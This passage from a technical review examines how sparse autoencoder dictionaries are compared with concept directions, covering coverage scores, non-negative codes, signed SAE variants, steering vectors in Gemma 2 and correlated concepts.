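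Length also complicates the random-CBM control. The trained SAE covered the random CBM's rows about as well as it covered random atoms (0.098 and 0.096), but it covered the real CUB attributes much better (0.248). The real CBM's longer rows may explain part of this gap. But with the random dictionary, where only length matters, coverage was just a quarter higher for CBM rows than for atoms (0.650 and 0.515). Most of the gap is therefore probably due to direction, so this control is better evidence than the raw coverage scores.

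### Trained atoms

Wendel's theorem does not apply to trained dictionaries. It assumes that atoms are independent and that each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Training breaks both assumptions because it fits all atoms to the same activations. For example, ResNet-50's activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. If an archetypal SAE's atoms were weighted averages of these activations, its dictionary would have no negative entries, and its cone would lie in a half-space however many atoms it had.

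The small difference in angles that Rocchi and colleagues measured can have a large effect. If the median cosine of 0.034 comes from one direction $u$ that all the atoms share, and the atoms are otherwise random, then each atom has a component of $\sqrt{0.034} = 0.184$ along $u$. All the atoms then lie on the same side of the hyperplane perpendicular to $u$, so the cone is no longer the whole space.

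Most concept directions are nearly at right angles to $u$. Rebuilding one of length one still takes a total weight of at least 12, but this weight now adds an unwanted component of at least $12 \times 0.184 = 2.2$ along $u$, which is more than twice as long as the concept direction itself. The best compromise uses much smaller weights and rebuilds at most

$$\frac{0.084^2}{0.084^2 + 0.184^2} \approx 0.17$$

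of the squared length, where 0.084 is the cosine of the best atom. A lean of two degrees between typical atoms would thus reduce the unpenalised coverage from 0.99 to 0.17 or less. The measured value for random atoms rebuilt by the ResNet-50 dictionary trained on CUB, with the penalty, was 0.096.

Random dictionaries plausibly cover more because trained atoms are more compact, but that compactness need not come from meaningful concepts. The direction the trained atoms share could be the average activation, if the decoder bias does not fully absorb it. Rocchi and colleagues could test this by subtracting the mean atom from every atom and recalculating coverage.

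Compactness does not explain the lowest scores. The ViT dictionary trained on ImageNet covered 0.450 of the random atoms but only 0.013 of the concept directions it was supposed to contain, a ratio of about 35. For DINOv2 the ratio was 27. The concept directions seem to point away from the atoms. This may be because most of the 3,545 concepts are absent from most photographs. A CBM row should give low scores to most photographs, and it can do so by pointing away from the average activation, while the atoms have to point towards the activations to rebuild them. The rows are also directions for reading concepts from activations, and such directions may lie far outside the cone even if the SAE has the correct atoms.

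### Differences between SAE families

Rocchi and colleagues compared the six families on CUB. The table gives coverage for all three networks and the other measures for ResNet-50, with the untrained TopK SAE in the last row.

| | Coverage, ResNet-50 | Coverage, ViT | Coverage, DINOv2 | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.729 | 0.576 | 0.750 | 0.978 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.577 | 0.752 | 0.978 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
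| TopK | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.956 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| BatchTopK | 0.641 | 0.279 | 0.377 | 0.962 | 0.093 | 0.087 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.631 | 0.686 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| Archetypal | 0.541 | 0.274 | 0.369 | 0.955 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| Untrained TopK | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.850 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Rocchi and colleagues prefer the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs because of their high coverage and good alignment, and suggest that these designs discover a broader range of concepts. The alignment scores support this preference for all three networks, but the coverage scores do not, since an untrained dictionary scores about as high on ResNet-50 and DINOv2 and higher on ViT. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also have lower F1 scores than TopK. Sparsity was matched across the SAE families only where feasible, so some of the differences may come from the number of active features rather than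 the design.

On ResNet-50, the matching-pursuit SAE did no better than the untrained SAE on any of the four measures. Under the researchers' rule for interpreting the measures together, it did not find the attributes. It did better on the other two networks, with the highest F1 of any family on ViT (0.133), but its alignment was lower than the untrained SAE's on both.

The ranking of the families hardly changed with other kinds of CBM. In an independent or a sequential CBM, the concept layer learns only from the attribute labels, not from the species loss. Coverage for ResNet-50 was then 0.83 for ReLU and 0.12 for TopK, compared with 0.70 and 0.18 for a joint CBM in the same experiment. ReLU's higher coverage is therefore not a side effect of joint training. As expected, the independent and sequential versions gave almost identical results, since they differ only in how the species classifier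 learns and none of the measures use that classifier.

### Sparsity and expansion factor

Rocchi and colleagues report that letting more features be active substantially improves coverage, R² and F1 but lowers geometric alignment, and that intermediate settings are a "sweet spot" between the two. They give the best range as about 0.01–0.05%, which must be a slip because the lowest setting they tested was 0.12%. The range matches their settings of 0.012 to 0.05 only if the numbers are fractions, which would make it 1.2% to 5% of features. Their default of 0.5% is below that range.

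The results for DINOv2 on ImageNet do not have a sweet spot. As the share of active features rose from 0.24% to 10%,

- coverage rose from 0.011 to 0.923,
- R² barely changed, from 0.791 to 0.801,
- F1 fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.148,
- activation alignment rose from 0.229 to 0.318, and
- geometric alignment fell from 0.143 to 0.074.

Only coverage improved substantially. The statement about F1 fits an earlier version of the paper, in which F1 for ResNet-50 on CUB rose from 0.10 to 0.36, but it doesn't fit these later averages over three seeds. The geometric alignment scores are hard to interpret because their chance level is unknown. For 3,545 random, independent concept directions in 768 dimensions, the chance level of the top-20 score is about 0.11, and the SAEs with the most active features scored below that. But the real concept directions overlap, which lowers the chance level.

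The second sweet spot is an expansion factor of 2. Beyond this, according to the researchers, coverage levels off while alignment continues to fall. Coverage does not level off at 2 in any of the six cases:

| Coverage by expansion factor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.070 | 0.234 | 0.608 | 0.788 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.079 | 0.201 | 0.438 | 0.800 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.381 | 0.797 |
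| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.034 | 0.167 | 0.713 | 0.937 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.763 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.702 |

F1 gives the best support for a factor of 2, peaking there for ViT on CUB (0.130) and ImageNet (0.172) and for DINOv2 on ImageNet (0.151). On CUB, F1 is highest at a factor of 1 for ResNet-50 and DINOv2, and lowest at a factor of 8 for all three networks. The paper's main text describes F1 as declining with larger dictionaries, but its appendix describes it as improving.

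The rise in coverage is also weak evidence that larger dictionaries contain more of the concepts, because more atoms make it easier to rebuild any vector, including a random one. Rebuilding random vectors of the same lengths with each dictionary would show how much of the rise is specific to the concepts.

### Layers of ResNet-50

To compare layers, Rocchi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with an expansion factor of 4 on the output of each of ResNet-50's four stages. The last stage had the highest coverage, R² and F1. Its coverage was 0.61 on CUB and 0.71 on ImageNet, while no earlier stage exceeded 0.06. This fits the common view that early layers represent edges, colours and textures, and late layers represent objects and their parts.

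This doesn't necessarily conflict with geometric alignment being highest in the first stage, because the number of dimensions doubles from each stage to the next, and random vectors have higher cosines in fewer dimensions. The table compares the scores with the chance level for independent random directions.

| Stage | Dimensions | CUB score | CUB chance level | ImageNet score | ImageNet chance level |
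|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.199 | 0.124 | 0.247 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.217 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.068 |

On ImageNet, the score rises from 1.3 times chance in the first stage to 1.8 times chance in the last. On CUB, it is about 1.6 to 1.7 times chance in the first and last stages and lower in between. Early layers appear to have an advantage mostly because they have fewer dimensions.

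### Huskies and wolves

The researchers also applied the method to the network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, a standard test case because wolves often appear in snow. They assigned each photograph a concept based on its most active SAE feature and counted the concepts for each animal. Some concepts were much more frequent for one animal than for the other, and the researchers relate this to the known differences in background. This suggests that the comparison could be used to find biases in a dataset. But the labels came from a given list of 70 concepts, so the method could only identify a bias if the relevant concept was on the list.

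The same SAE had a coverage of 0.71 on the full list of concepts, but 0.57 on both the 35 most frequent concepts and the 10 most frequent. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only for the same set of concepts, even on one network.

### Whether R² used held-out photographs

With ResNet-50 on CUB, R² was 0.879 for 2,048 features and 0.952 for 4,096, but 1.0000 for 8,192 and 16,384 features on every seed. That would mean the SAE's code perfectly predicts every attribute score on every photograph.

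A regression with more features than photographs can produce such a perfect fit by itself, and CUB has only 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. Rocchi and colleagues don't mention held-out photographs when they define R², and their results suggest that they fitted and scored the regression on the same photographs. When they varied the size of the TopK dictionaries on CUB, every dictionary with fewer than 5,794 features had an R² below 0.96. DINOv2 first reached 1.0000 at 6,144 features. ViT reached 0.977 at that size, possibly because some of its features were never active and could not help with the fit.

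Smaller dictionaries would benefit too. Fitting 4,096 features to pure noise on 5,794 photographs gives an expected R² of 4,096/5,793, or 0.71. The random CBM's R² is also 0.71. The match may be a coincidence, since an SAE that reconstructs activations well can predict even a random CBM's scores. Either way, an R² of 0.957 on CUB is much less impressive if the baseline is 0.71.

The same problem affects the comparison of layers on CUB, because the number of SAE features doubled at each stage, from 1,024 to 8,192. The ImageNet results are more trustworthy because the dataset has 50,000 validation photographs and more than a million for training. With that many, overfitting could add at most about 0.08 to the R² of a dictionary with 4,096 features. The gap between trained and untrained SAEs, such as 0.763 against 0.204 for ViT, is far too large for overfitting to explain.

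## The assumption that codes are non-negative

Coverage allows only non-negative weights on the atoms because SAEs and CBMs both have non-negative codes. This constraint is reasonable for a single activation, which may well be a sum of the concepts in a photograph, but less reasonable for a concept direction, which may need negative weights even if the dictionary has all the right atoms.

### Where non-negativity comes from

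In an SAE, the non-negativity constraint comes from the function that makes the code sparse, such as ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK. The ReLU inside TopK rarely matters, because the $K$ largest values are all positive as long as at least $K$ of the thousands of values are positive.

*AbsTopK* derives these functions from optimisation problems in which the requirement that activities be non-negative is separate from the penalty for using features. Sparsity does not require non-negative activities, and older sparse coding methods allowed negative ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls non-negativity a "common but non-essential choice" that reflects the idea that each component contributes in one direction.

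In a CBM, the sigmoid keeps concept scores non-negative. Each score estimates the probability that a label applies, whereas an SAE activation is an amount with no upper limit. A score of 0.5 for "striped belly" means an estimated 50% chance that the label applies, not that the belly is half as striped as usual. The value before the sigmoid can be negative, which counts as evidence against the concept.

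Rocchi and colleagues take both constraints to mean that concepts add to an activation and never subtract from it. This is natural for parts of a bird, because a bird can lack a crest but can't have a negative amount of one. It is less natural for a quantity that varies in both directions from a typical value, such as the brightness of a photograph.

Suppose that brightness moves the activation along a direction $d$ by an amount $s$ between −1 and 1. A non-negative SAE can represent this in two ways. It can use one atom $d$ for bright photographs and another atom $-d$ for dark ones, or it can move its decoder bias to the dark end, at $-d$, and use a single atom $d$ with an activity of $s + 1$. If most photographs have typical brightness ($s$ near 0), the single atom is active on nearly all of them, so the sparsity penalty favors the pair of opposite atoms.

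Researchers find pairs of features with opposite atoms in trained SAEs. Dorrell uses a toy model in which the data vary along only one direction to explain the pairs that are active on many inputs, and concludes that the training objective alone can produce them. Such a pair is therefore weak evidence that the network treats the two opposite directions as separate concepts.

### A concept direction is a difference

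An SAE's reconstructions lie in a cone that starts at the decoder bias, while the concept cone starts at zero. For a single activation, subtracting the bias removes this difference.

A concept direction like the difference of means is not an activation, though. It is the difference between two averages, and the bias cancels out. If $\bar{z}_j^{+}$ is the average activity of feature $j$ on photographs with the concept and $\bar{z}_j^{-}$ its average on photographs without it, the difference between the average reconstructions is

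$$\sum_j (\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-})\, d_j.$$

All the activations are non-negative, but the differences between them can be negative. Any feature that is less active when the concept is present has a negative weight.

Take a dictionary with two atoms of length one at right angles to each other, $d_1$ for stripes and $d_2$ for areas of solid colour. Birds with striped bellies have more of the first and less of the second. Leaving out the bias, suppose that the averages are

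$$\mu^{+} = 2d_1 + d_2, \qquad \mu^{-} = d_1 + 3d_2.$$

Both averages lie in the cone, and the SAE rebuilds both perfectly. The difference of means is

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = d_1 - 2d_2.$$

The best fit with non-negative weights minimises $(1 - \alpha_1)^2 + (-2 - \alpha_2)^2$, so $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, which drops $d_2$ altogether. The rebuilt direction has squared length 1 and the original has squared length $1 + 4 = 5$, so the coverage without a penalty is 0.2. A reader could take this score to mean that four fifths of the concept is missing, even though both atoms are in the dictionary.

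The score also depends on which group has the label. If the attribute were "no stripes on the belly", the direction would be $-d_1 + 2d_2$, the best fit would be $2d_2$, and the coverage would be 0.8, even though the photographs, network and dictionary are the same. When the dictionary's atoms are orthogonal, coverage is the share of the direction's squared length that comes from features that become more active. If the atoms also account for the whole direction, the coverages of an attribute and its opposite add up to 1.

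Probes can have the same problem. If the activations within each group vary equally in all directions, a well-fitted linear probe points along the difference of means, so its coverage in this example is also 0.2.

### Steering vectors in Gemma 2

Language-model researchers encountered the problem when they tried to interpret steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Steering vectors are often differences of means, which makes them concept directions learned from labels. Early attempts to decompose them with SAEs found features with no obvious relevance, and the rebuilt vectors often no longer steered the model. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) was the first paper to show clearly why.

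Their main example is corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. They used 290 pairs of prompts to compute the steering vector and another 50 to test it. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change in how it treats users. One prompt ends with the letter of the corrigible answer and the other with the letter of the alternative. The steering vector is the average difference between the layer 14 activations at these letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The SAE, from the public Gemma Scope collection, has 16,384 features.

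The SAE gave the steering vector nearly the same code as a vector of zeros. The most active feature, number 4888, had an activity of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector. The next, number 15603, had activities of 36.3 and 35.9. Four of the five most active features were the same. A zero vector contains no concepts, so its code can only come from the SAE's biases, and the steering vector's code evidently came mostly from them too. The same two features were also the most active for the steering vectors of six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

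In the codes of the original prompts, 51.2% of the features active on either kind of prompt were more active on the negative prompts. The steering vector should have negative weights on these features, but an SAE can only give them zero or positive weights. Of the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt, 44 to 58 had negative differences, depending on the behaviour.

A share near one half is not surprising, because random differences would also be negative about half the time. The researchers did not measure how much of the steering effect depended on the negative weights. Still, negative differences are common, so a method that deletes them discards much of the comparison between the two kinds of prompt.

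The clearest case is a pair of features, 14004 and 3517, whose directions have a cosine of −0.82. Feature 14004 was much more active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should subtract it, but the SAE gave it an activity of 0.00. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but the SAE activated it for the steering vector because subtracting one direction resembles adding its near-opposite. Anyone reading the code would conclude that the vector adds a concept that hardly occurs in the prompts.

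Coverage can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a concept direction is the negative of one atom, and the dictionary has another atom with a cosine of −0.82 to the first. The best non-negative fit would use the second atom with a weight of 0.82. The coverage would be $0.82^2 = 0.67$, all of it from an atom that may have nothing to do with the concept.

### Two separate problems and a remedy

The similarity to the zero vector and the missing negative weights have different causes. The similarity arises because the SAE learned to encode activations, whereas a steering vector is a difference between activations. Steering vectors are much shorter than typical activations, so the encoder's biases have a disproportionate effect. Making the vector longer does not solve this, because all activations in the layer share a large constant part. This part points away from the encoder vector of feature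 4888, and the SAE learned a large positive bias to offset it. Subtracting activations removes the constant part, but the encoder still adds the bias.

The lack of negative weights is a separate problem from the encoder's biases, and it would remain even if an SAE could encode vectors of any length perfectly. Coverage fits weights directly to the atoms without using the encoder, so only the lack of negative weights affects it.

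| Method | Unfamiliar input to the encoder | Missing negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the difference | yes | yes |
| Lengthen the difference, then encode it | yes | yes |
| Fit non-negative weights to the atoms (coverage) | no | yes |
| Fit weights of either sign to the atoms | no | no |
| Encode each side, then subtract the codes | no | no |

Allowing negative weights can make the test trivial unless the number or total size of the weights is limited. The 4,096 atoms of a typical ResNet-50 dictionary can easily span all 2,048 dimensions, and signed weights can then rebuild any vector exactly, whether or not it represents a concept. The fit also doesn't show whether a vector subtracts one feature or adds a nearly opposite one. Mayne and colleagues suggest that both interpretations may be valid, since adding the same vector could strengthen one feature in one context and weaken the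 opposite feature in another.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two prompts of each pair separately, subtracting the codes, and averaging the differences. This avoids the ambiguity for the prompts that define the vector, because their codes show which features were active. In the example with stripes and solid colour, the codes are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and their difference, $(1, -2)$, rebuilds the concept direction exactly. The SAE receives only real activations and needs no changes, because the negative weight comes from the subtraction.

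They proposed this method as future work and did not test it. They note that it involves two reconstruction errors instead of one. The errors need not add up, though. If $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the average errors on the two sides, then

$$v = \sum_j (\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-})\, d_j + (r^{+} - r^{-}),$$

and whatever part of the error is common to both sides cancels. The length of $r^{+} - r^{-}$ relative to $v$ indicates how much of the concept the SAE misses.

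The same calculation would work for the bird attributes. A researcher would average the SAE's codes separately for photographs of birds with and without striped bellies, subtract one average from the other, and check whether a few features account for most of the difference. The concept direction does not have to lie in the cone for this to work. Activations can therefore have non-negative codes while concepts have negative weights, and the low coverage in the example comes from a flaw in the test rather than in the SAE.

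### AbsTopK

A more radical response is to let the SAE's own activities be negative. AbsTopK keeps the $K$ values with the largest magnitudes, along with their signs. With $K = 2$ and feature values of 5, −4 and 1, TopK keeps 5 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. One feature can then move the activation in either direction along its atom. In one example from *AbsTopK*, a feature's activity was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

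The researchers trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, with an expansion factor of 16. AbsTopK generally had the lowest reconstruction error. They state that it also outperformed the other two across all the probing and steering tasks, but their detailed results, which cover six tasks and eight combinations of model and layer, show it best in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and behind in seven. It led in all eight combinations on the two tasks that test whether switching off features removes a particular concept.

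SAE features were also compared with a difference of means for steering models to refuse harmful requests. HarmBench measures the safety of the responses and MMLU measures general knowledge. Higher scores are better on both.

| HarmBench / MMLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
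| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

Without steering, the HarmBench scores were 17.0 for Qwen and 19.0 for Gemma, so all three methods work. AbsTopK did better than TopK in every comparison. The difference of means was safer than AbsTopK in three of the four cases, by at most one point, and AbsTopK preserved slightly more general knowledge in three. AbsTopK features were about as useful for steering as a direction learned from labels, and TopK features were only a little less useful.

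### A less favourable comparison

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared AbsTopK with TopK under the same training procedure and got mixed results. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on two kinds of synthetic data, on the language model Pythia-160M and on the image network DINOv2. They trained each SAE repeatedly from different random starting points and measured stability as the average cosine between matched atoms from two runs, ignoring the sign.

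| | Reconstruction error, TopK | Reconstruction error, AbsTopK | Stability, TopK | Stability, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent atoms | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

On synthetic data, AbsTopK was better on both measures. But the true activities came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A TopK SAE would need two atoms for each of the 4,096 true directions, but it had only 4,096 atoms.

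On the two real networks, AbsTopK was more stable but had 7–8% more reconstruction error. If most concepts in these networks were two-sided, signed activities should have helped, as they did in the synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their result contradicts the one in *AbsTopK*.

AbsTopK also scored lower than TopK on all four downstream measures for Pythia-160M, though the gap was very small on probing for known concepts (0.906 against 0.909). It scored 0.330 against 0.381 on removing spurious correlations, and 0.031 against 0.043 on removing one concept without affecting others. *AbsTopK* found the method's most consistent advantage on these two kinds of task. Nelson and colleagues note that the test for spurious correlations sets features to zero, which may favour TopK because zero clearly means that the concept is absent.

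### Sign-aware gated SAEs

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, added signs to a different design. A gated SAE decides whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, so the sparsity penalty doesn't shrink the activities. The sign-aware version has a dead zone around zero. Without its offsets, the simplest version that the researchers recommend is

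$$z_j = \begin{cases} g_j t_j & \text{if } |t_j| > \theta_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad t_j = d_j \cdot (a - b_{\text{dec}}),$$

where training sets the threshold $\theta_j$ and the scale $g_j$. The number of active features can vary between inputs, unlike in AbsTopK.

If a share $p$ of all features comes in opposite pairs, a signed SAE needs only $1 - p/2$ times as many features as a non-negative one. On synthetic data in which every direction was two-sided, 128 signed features were practically as accurate as 256 non-negative ones.

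The researchers then tested whether signed SAEs could match ordinary gated SAEs on real activations with half as many features. They used activations from three places in the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The signed SAEs had 16,384 features and the gated SAEs had 32,768, with 64 active on average. The signed SAEs explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the gated SAEs did.

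This is weaker evidence for two-sided concepts than it seems, because many features of the ordinary SAEs were dead (never active). On the outputs of one Pythia-1B layer, 74% were dead, which left about 8,600 working features. The signed SAE had nearly twice as many, about 16,350. When both designs had 16,384 features, the signed SAE explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more of the variance in the two MLP outputs (the MLP is one of the two main parts of each layer). Elsewhere, it explained practically the same amount or up to 0.8 points less. At this size, the signed SAEs also had a smaller share of dead features in five of the six places, but in the sixth their share was 10 percentage points higher. In one place, 57% of their features were still dead.

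AbsTopK did worse on reconstruction in this study too, so the disadvantage that Nelson and colleagues found on real activations was not unique to their training procedure. With 32,768 features on the same Pythia-1B outputs, AbsTopK explained 66.6% of the variance, compared with 71.1% for the ordinary gated SAE and 74.1% for the signed one. AbsTopK also used a different kind of encoder, so the signs are not the only difference.

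### Whether the two sides of a feature are opposites

Signed features make a dictionary easier to compare with human concepts only if their two sides have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues tested whether they do, using 150 signed features that were active in both directions. Two language models independently described both sides of each feature from 12 pieces of text per side, then classified the relation between the sides. Neither model was told which method or sign the texts came from.

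The judges agreed on a clear opposition for only 2 of 135 features (1.5%). One of these contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones. They judged the two sides unrelated in 64% of the features, compared with 65% for sides taken at random from different features, 59% for AbsTopK, and 63% for the most nearly opposite pairs of features in ordinary gated SAEs. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides in only 36% of the signed features.

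The judges' agreement was moderate, and they recognised a relation between two samples from the same side of a feature in only 75% of cases, so they probably missed some real oppositions. But they correctly classified all four clear examples of opposites included as a check, and their errors are unlikely to explain why the signed features did no better than random pairings.

Signed features did better in an intervention experiment. The researchers set a feature's activity to strongly positive and strongly negative values and recorded how the probabilities of all possible next words changed. Their score is 1 if the two changes have exactly opposite effects and −1 if they have the same effect. Signed features averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 because pushing either way damaged the predictions similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite features in an ordinary gated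 SAE, raised one at a time, scored between −0.38 and −0.71. A signed feature can therefore control the output in both directions even if nobody can identify what it controls.

### The case for non-negative codes

The audit supports the main defence of non-negativity, which is that opposite directions can represent separate concepts. A network with more concepts than dimensions may assign opposite directions to two unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. A non-negative SAE can give each concept its own feature, whereas a signed SAE can save a feature by combining them into one that might mean "red wing" when positive and "long beak" when negative.

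Signs can also lead to a wrong decomposition where non-negative codes give the right one. In the earlier example of superposition, the directions for striped belly, red wing and long beak are 120 degrees apart in a plane, so $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 0$. A bird with a striped belly and a red wing has the activation

$$v_1 + v_2 = -v_3.$$

A signed SAE could describe this bird with one feature instead of two, as having a negative amount of long beak. Sparsity favours this description. If activities must be non-negative, the sparsest description is the correct one.

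A signed feature is harder to interpret, even when its two poles are opposites. Researchers must look at examples from both ends and find a description that covers both. Setting the feature to zero no longer moves the activation as far as possible from the concept, because the feature can also be negative. For yes-or-no attributes, it may be unclear what the negative end should represent. For example, a belly without stripes can be plain or spotted, and a feature with a single atom cannot represent these as separate directions.

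Wieciech and colleagues calculate when combining two features is cheap. If two concepts never occur together, are equally common and equally strong, and have directions of length one with a cosine $c$ of zero or less, the best single direction loses on average a share

$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

of their squared length. Exact opposites lose nothing. Two features with a cosine of −0.82, like the pair in Gemma 2, would lose 9%, and two at right angles would lose half.

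In the worked example, stripes and solid colour are poor candidates for a single signed feature. Their atoms are at right angles, and both can be present at once, as in a bird with a striped belly and plain wings. Two non-negative features can represent this combination, but one signed number cannot. Subtracting the two features' average activities gives the concept direction, including its negative weight.

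Signed SAEs also require different measures. The absolute value in the geometric alignment score is appropriate for features that can take either sign, although it wrongly raises the score of one-sided features that point opposite to the concept. The concept cone is no longer useful, because when weights can be negative, the weighted sums of atoms form a subspace, which for most large dictionaries is the whole activation space.

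## The assumption that concepts are independent

Many concepts tend to occur together, which further complicates the comparison. If most birds with one attribute also have a second, a difference of means, a probe and an SAE atom can disagree even if none of them is faulty. Discussions of this problem are easy to misread because "independent" can refer to four different properties.

### Four kinds of independence

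| Property | What it means | An example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical independence | The presence of one concept does not change the probability of another | Webbed feet and broad bills occur together in ducks |
| Independence across patches or tokens | The concepts in one part of an input do not predict those in the next | A wing covers several neighbouring patches of a photograph |
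| Linear independence | No direction is a weighted sum of the others | Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero |
| Orthogonality | The directions are at right angles | The earlier directions for stripes, $(1,0)$, and background, $(3,1)$, have a cosine of 0.95 |

Orthogonal directions are always linearly independent, but neither property has much to do with whether the concepts are statistically independent. The stripes and the background in the earlier example were statistically independent even though their directions nearly coincided, and two concepts that always occur together can have orthogonal directions. Under superposition, the directions for the full set of concepts cannot be linearly independent, because there are more directions than dimensions.

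"Correlation" can mean that concepts tend to occur together or that their directions overlap. In the "factor correlation" experiment in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the directions overlap because each contains part of a shared vector. The active factors are chosen uniformly at random, so they do not tend to occur together. When directions overlap, one learned direction can resemble several true ones, so the study compares methods only at the same level of overlap.

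### Where the cone framework assumes independence

Rocchi and colleagues begin with a model of how images arise. Each image has $K$ hidden factors, such as hair colour, pose and lighting, with the distribution

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_K) = P_1(c_1)\,P_2(c_2)\cdots P_K(c_K).$$

This product means that the factors are statistically independent. A concept is then a function that recovers one factor from the activation.

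None of the scores requires concepts to be independent. Coverage needs only the atoms and the CBM's rows, and the other scores need only vectors or codes, which can come from data with any correlations. But interpreting the scores does rely on independence. A low score suggests that an SAE has missed a concept only if we would expect a good SAE and a good CBM to learn similar directions for it, and there is less reason to expect this when concepts are correlated.

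Independence also matters in their example of 100 features that predict 100 concepts perfectly, although no feature has a correlation above about 0.1 with any concept. If every pair of concepts had a correlation $r$, each feature's correlation with each concept would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 99r}{100}}.$$

For $r = 0.25$, this is 0.51. Every feature would then appear to match every concept moderately well, even though each feature is still little more than a count of the concepts present.

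Theories of when SAEs work often make the same assumption. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that concepts are independent and identically distributed. They prove that an SAE with enough features can recover all of them if they are extremely rare and no two directions have a positive dot product. The proof works because almost every activation then contains at most one concept. Rarity ensures this only if the concepts are independent. If two independent concepts each occur in 1% of photographs, only 1% of the photographs with the first also have the second. But if the second occurs in 80% of the photographs with the first, that share stays at 80% when both become rarer.

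SAEs can also fail when concepts are independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with independent concepts. Three of them explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions.

### Two correlated concepts

Suppose that an activation is

$$a = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length one and are at right angles, and each strength is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Half of the photographs have concept 1. Concept 2 is present in 80% of the photographs with concept 1 and 20% of those without it, which gives the two concepts a correlation of 0.6.

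The difference of means for concept 1 is

$$v = d_1 + (0.8 - 0.2)\,d_2 = d_1 + 0.6\,d_2.$$

Its cosine with $d_1$ is $1/\sqrt{1.36} = 0.86$. If the concepts were independent, the two percentages would be equal and $d_2$ would cancel.

A linear probe fitted by least squares returns $d_1$, because $d_1 \cdot a$ equals $s_1$ exactly. Noise moves the probe towards the difference of means. Noise with a variance of 0.25 in each direction, the same as the variance of $s_1$, lowers the probe's cosine similarity with $d_1$ from 1 to 0.94.

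An SAE may learn a third direction. Both concepts are present in 40% of the photographs. With only the atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$, an SAE needs one active feature per photograph on average. If it has a spare feature, it can add an atom along $d_1 + d_2$ and use it whenever both concepts are present. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average falls to 0.6 active features. The new atom has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ with $d_1$.

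| Cosine with | Atom $d_1$ | Atom along $d_1 + d_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Probe | 1 | 0.71 |

The combined atom is therefore the best match for the difference of means, and $d_1$ is the best match for the probe. When features are compared by activity, the combined feature matches concept 1 better, with a correlation of 0.82. The feature with atom $d_1$ has exactly the right direction, but its correlation is 0.33 because it is now active only when concept 1 occurs alone.

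Each of the three vectors is correct for its own purpose. The difference of means describes how photographs with the concept differ on average from those without it, the probe's weights predict the label, and the combined atom makes the code sparser.

Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations converts the probe into a writing direction, but the result is again $d_1 + 0.6\,d_2$ because the formula treats one concept at a time, so the disagreement remains. Whitening lowers the cosine between the probe and the atom $d_1$ from 1 to 0.8.

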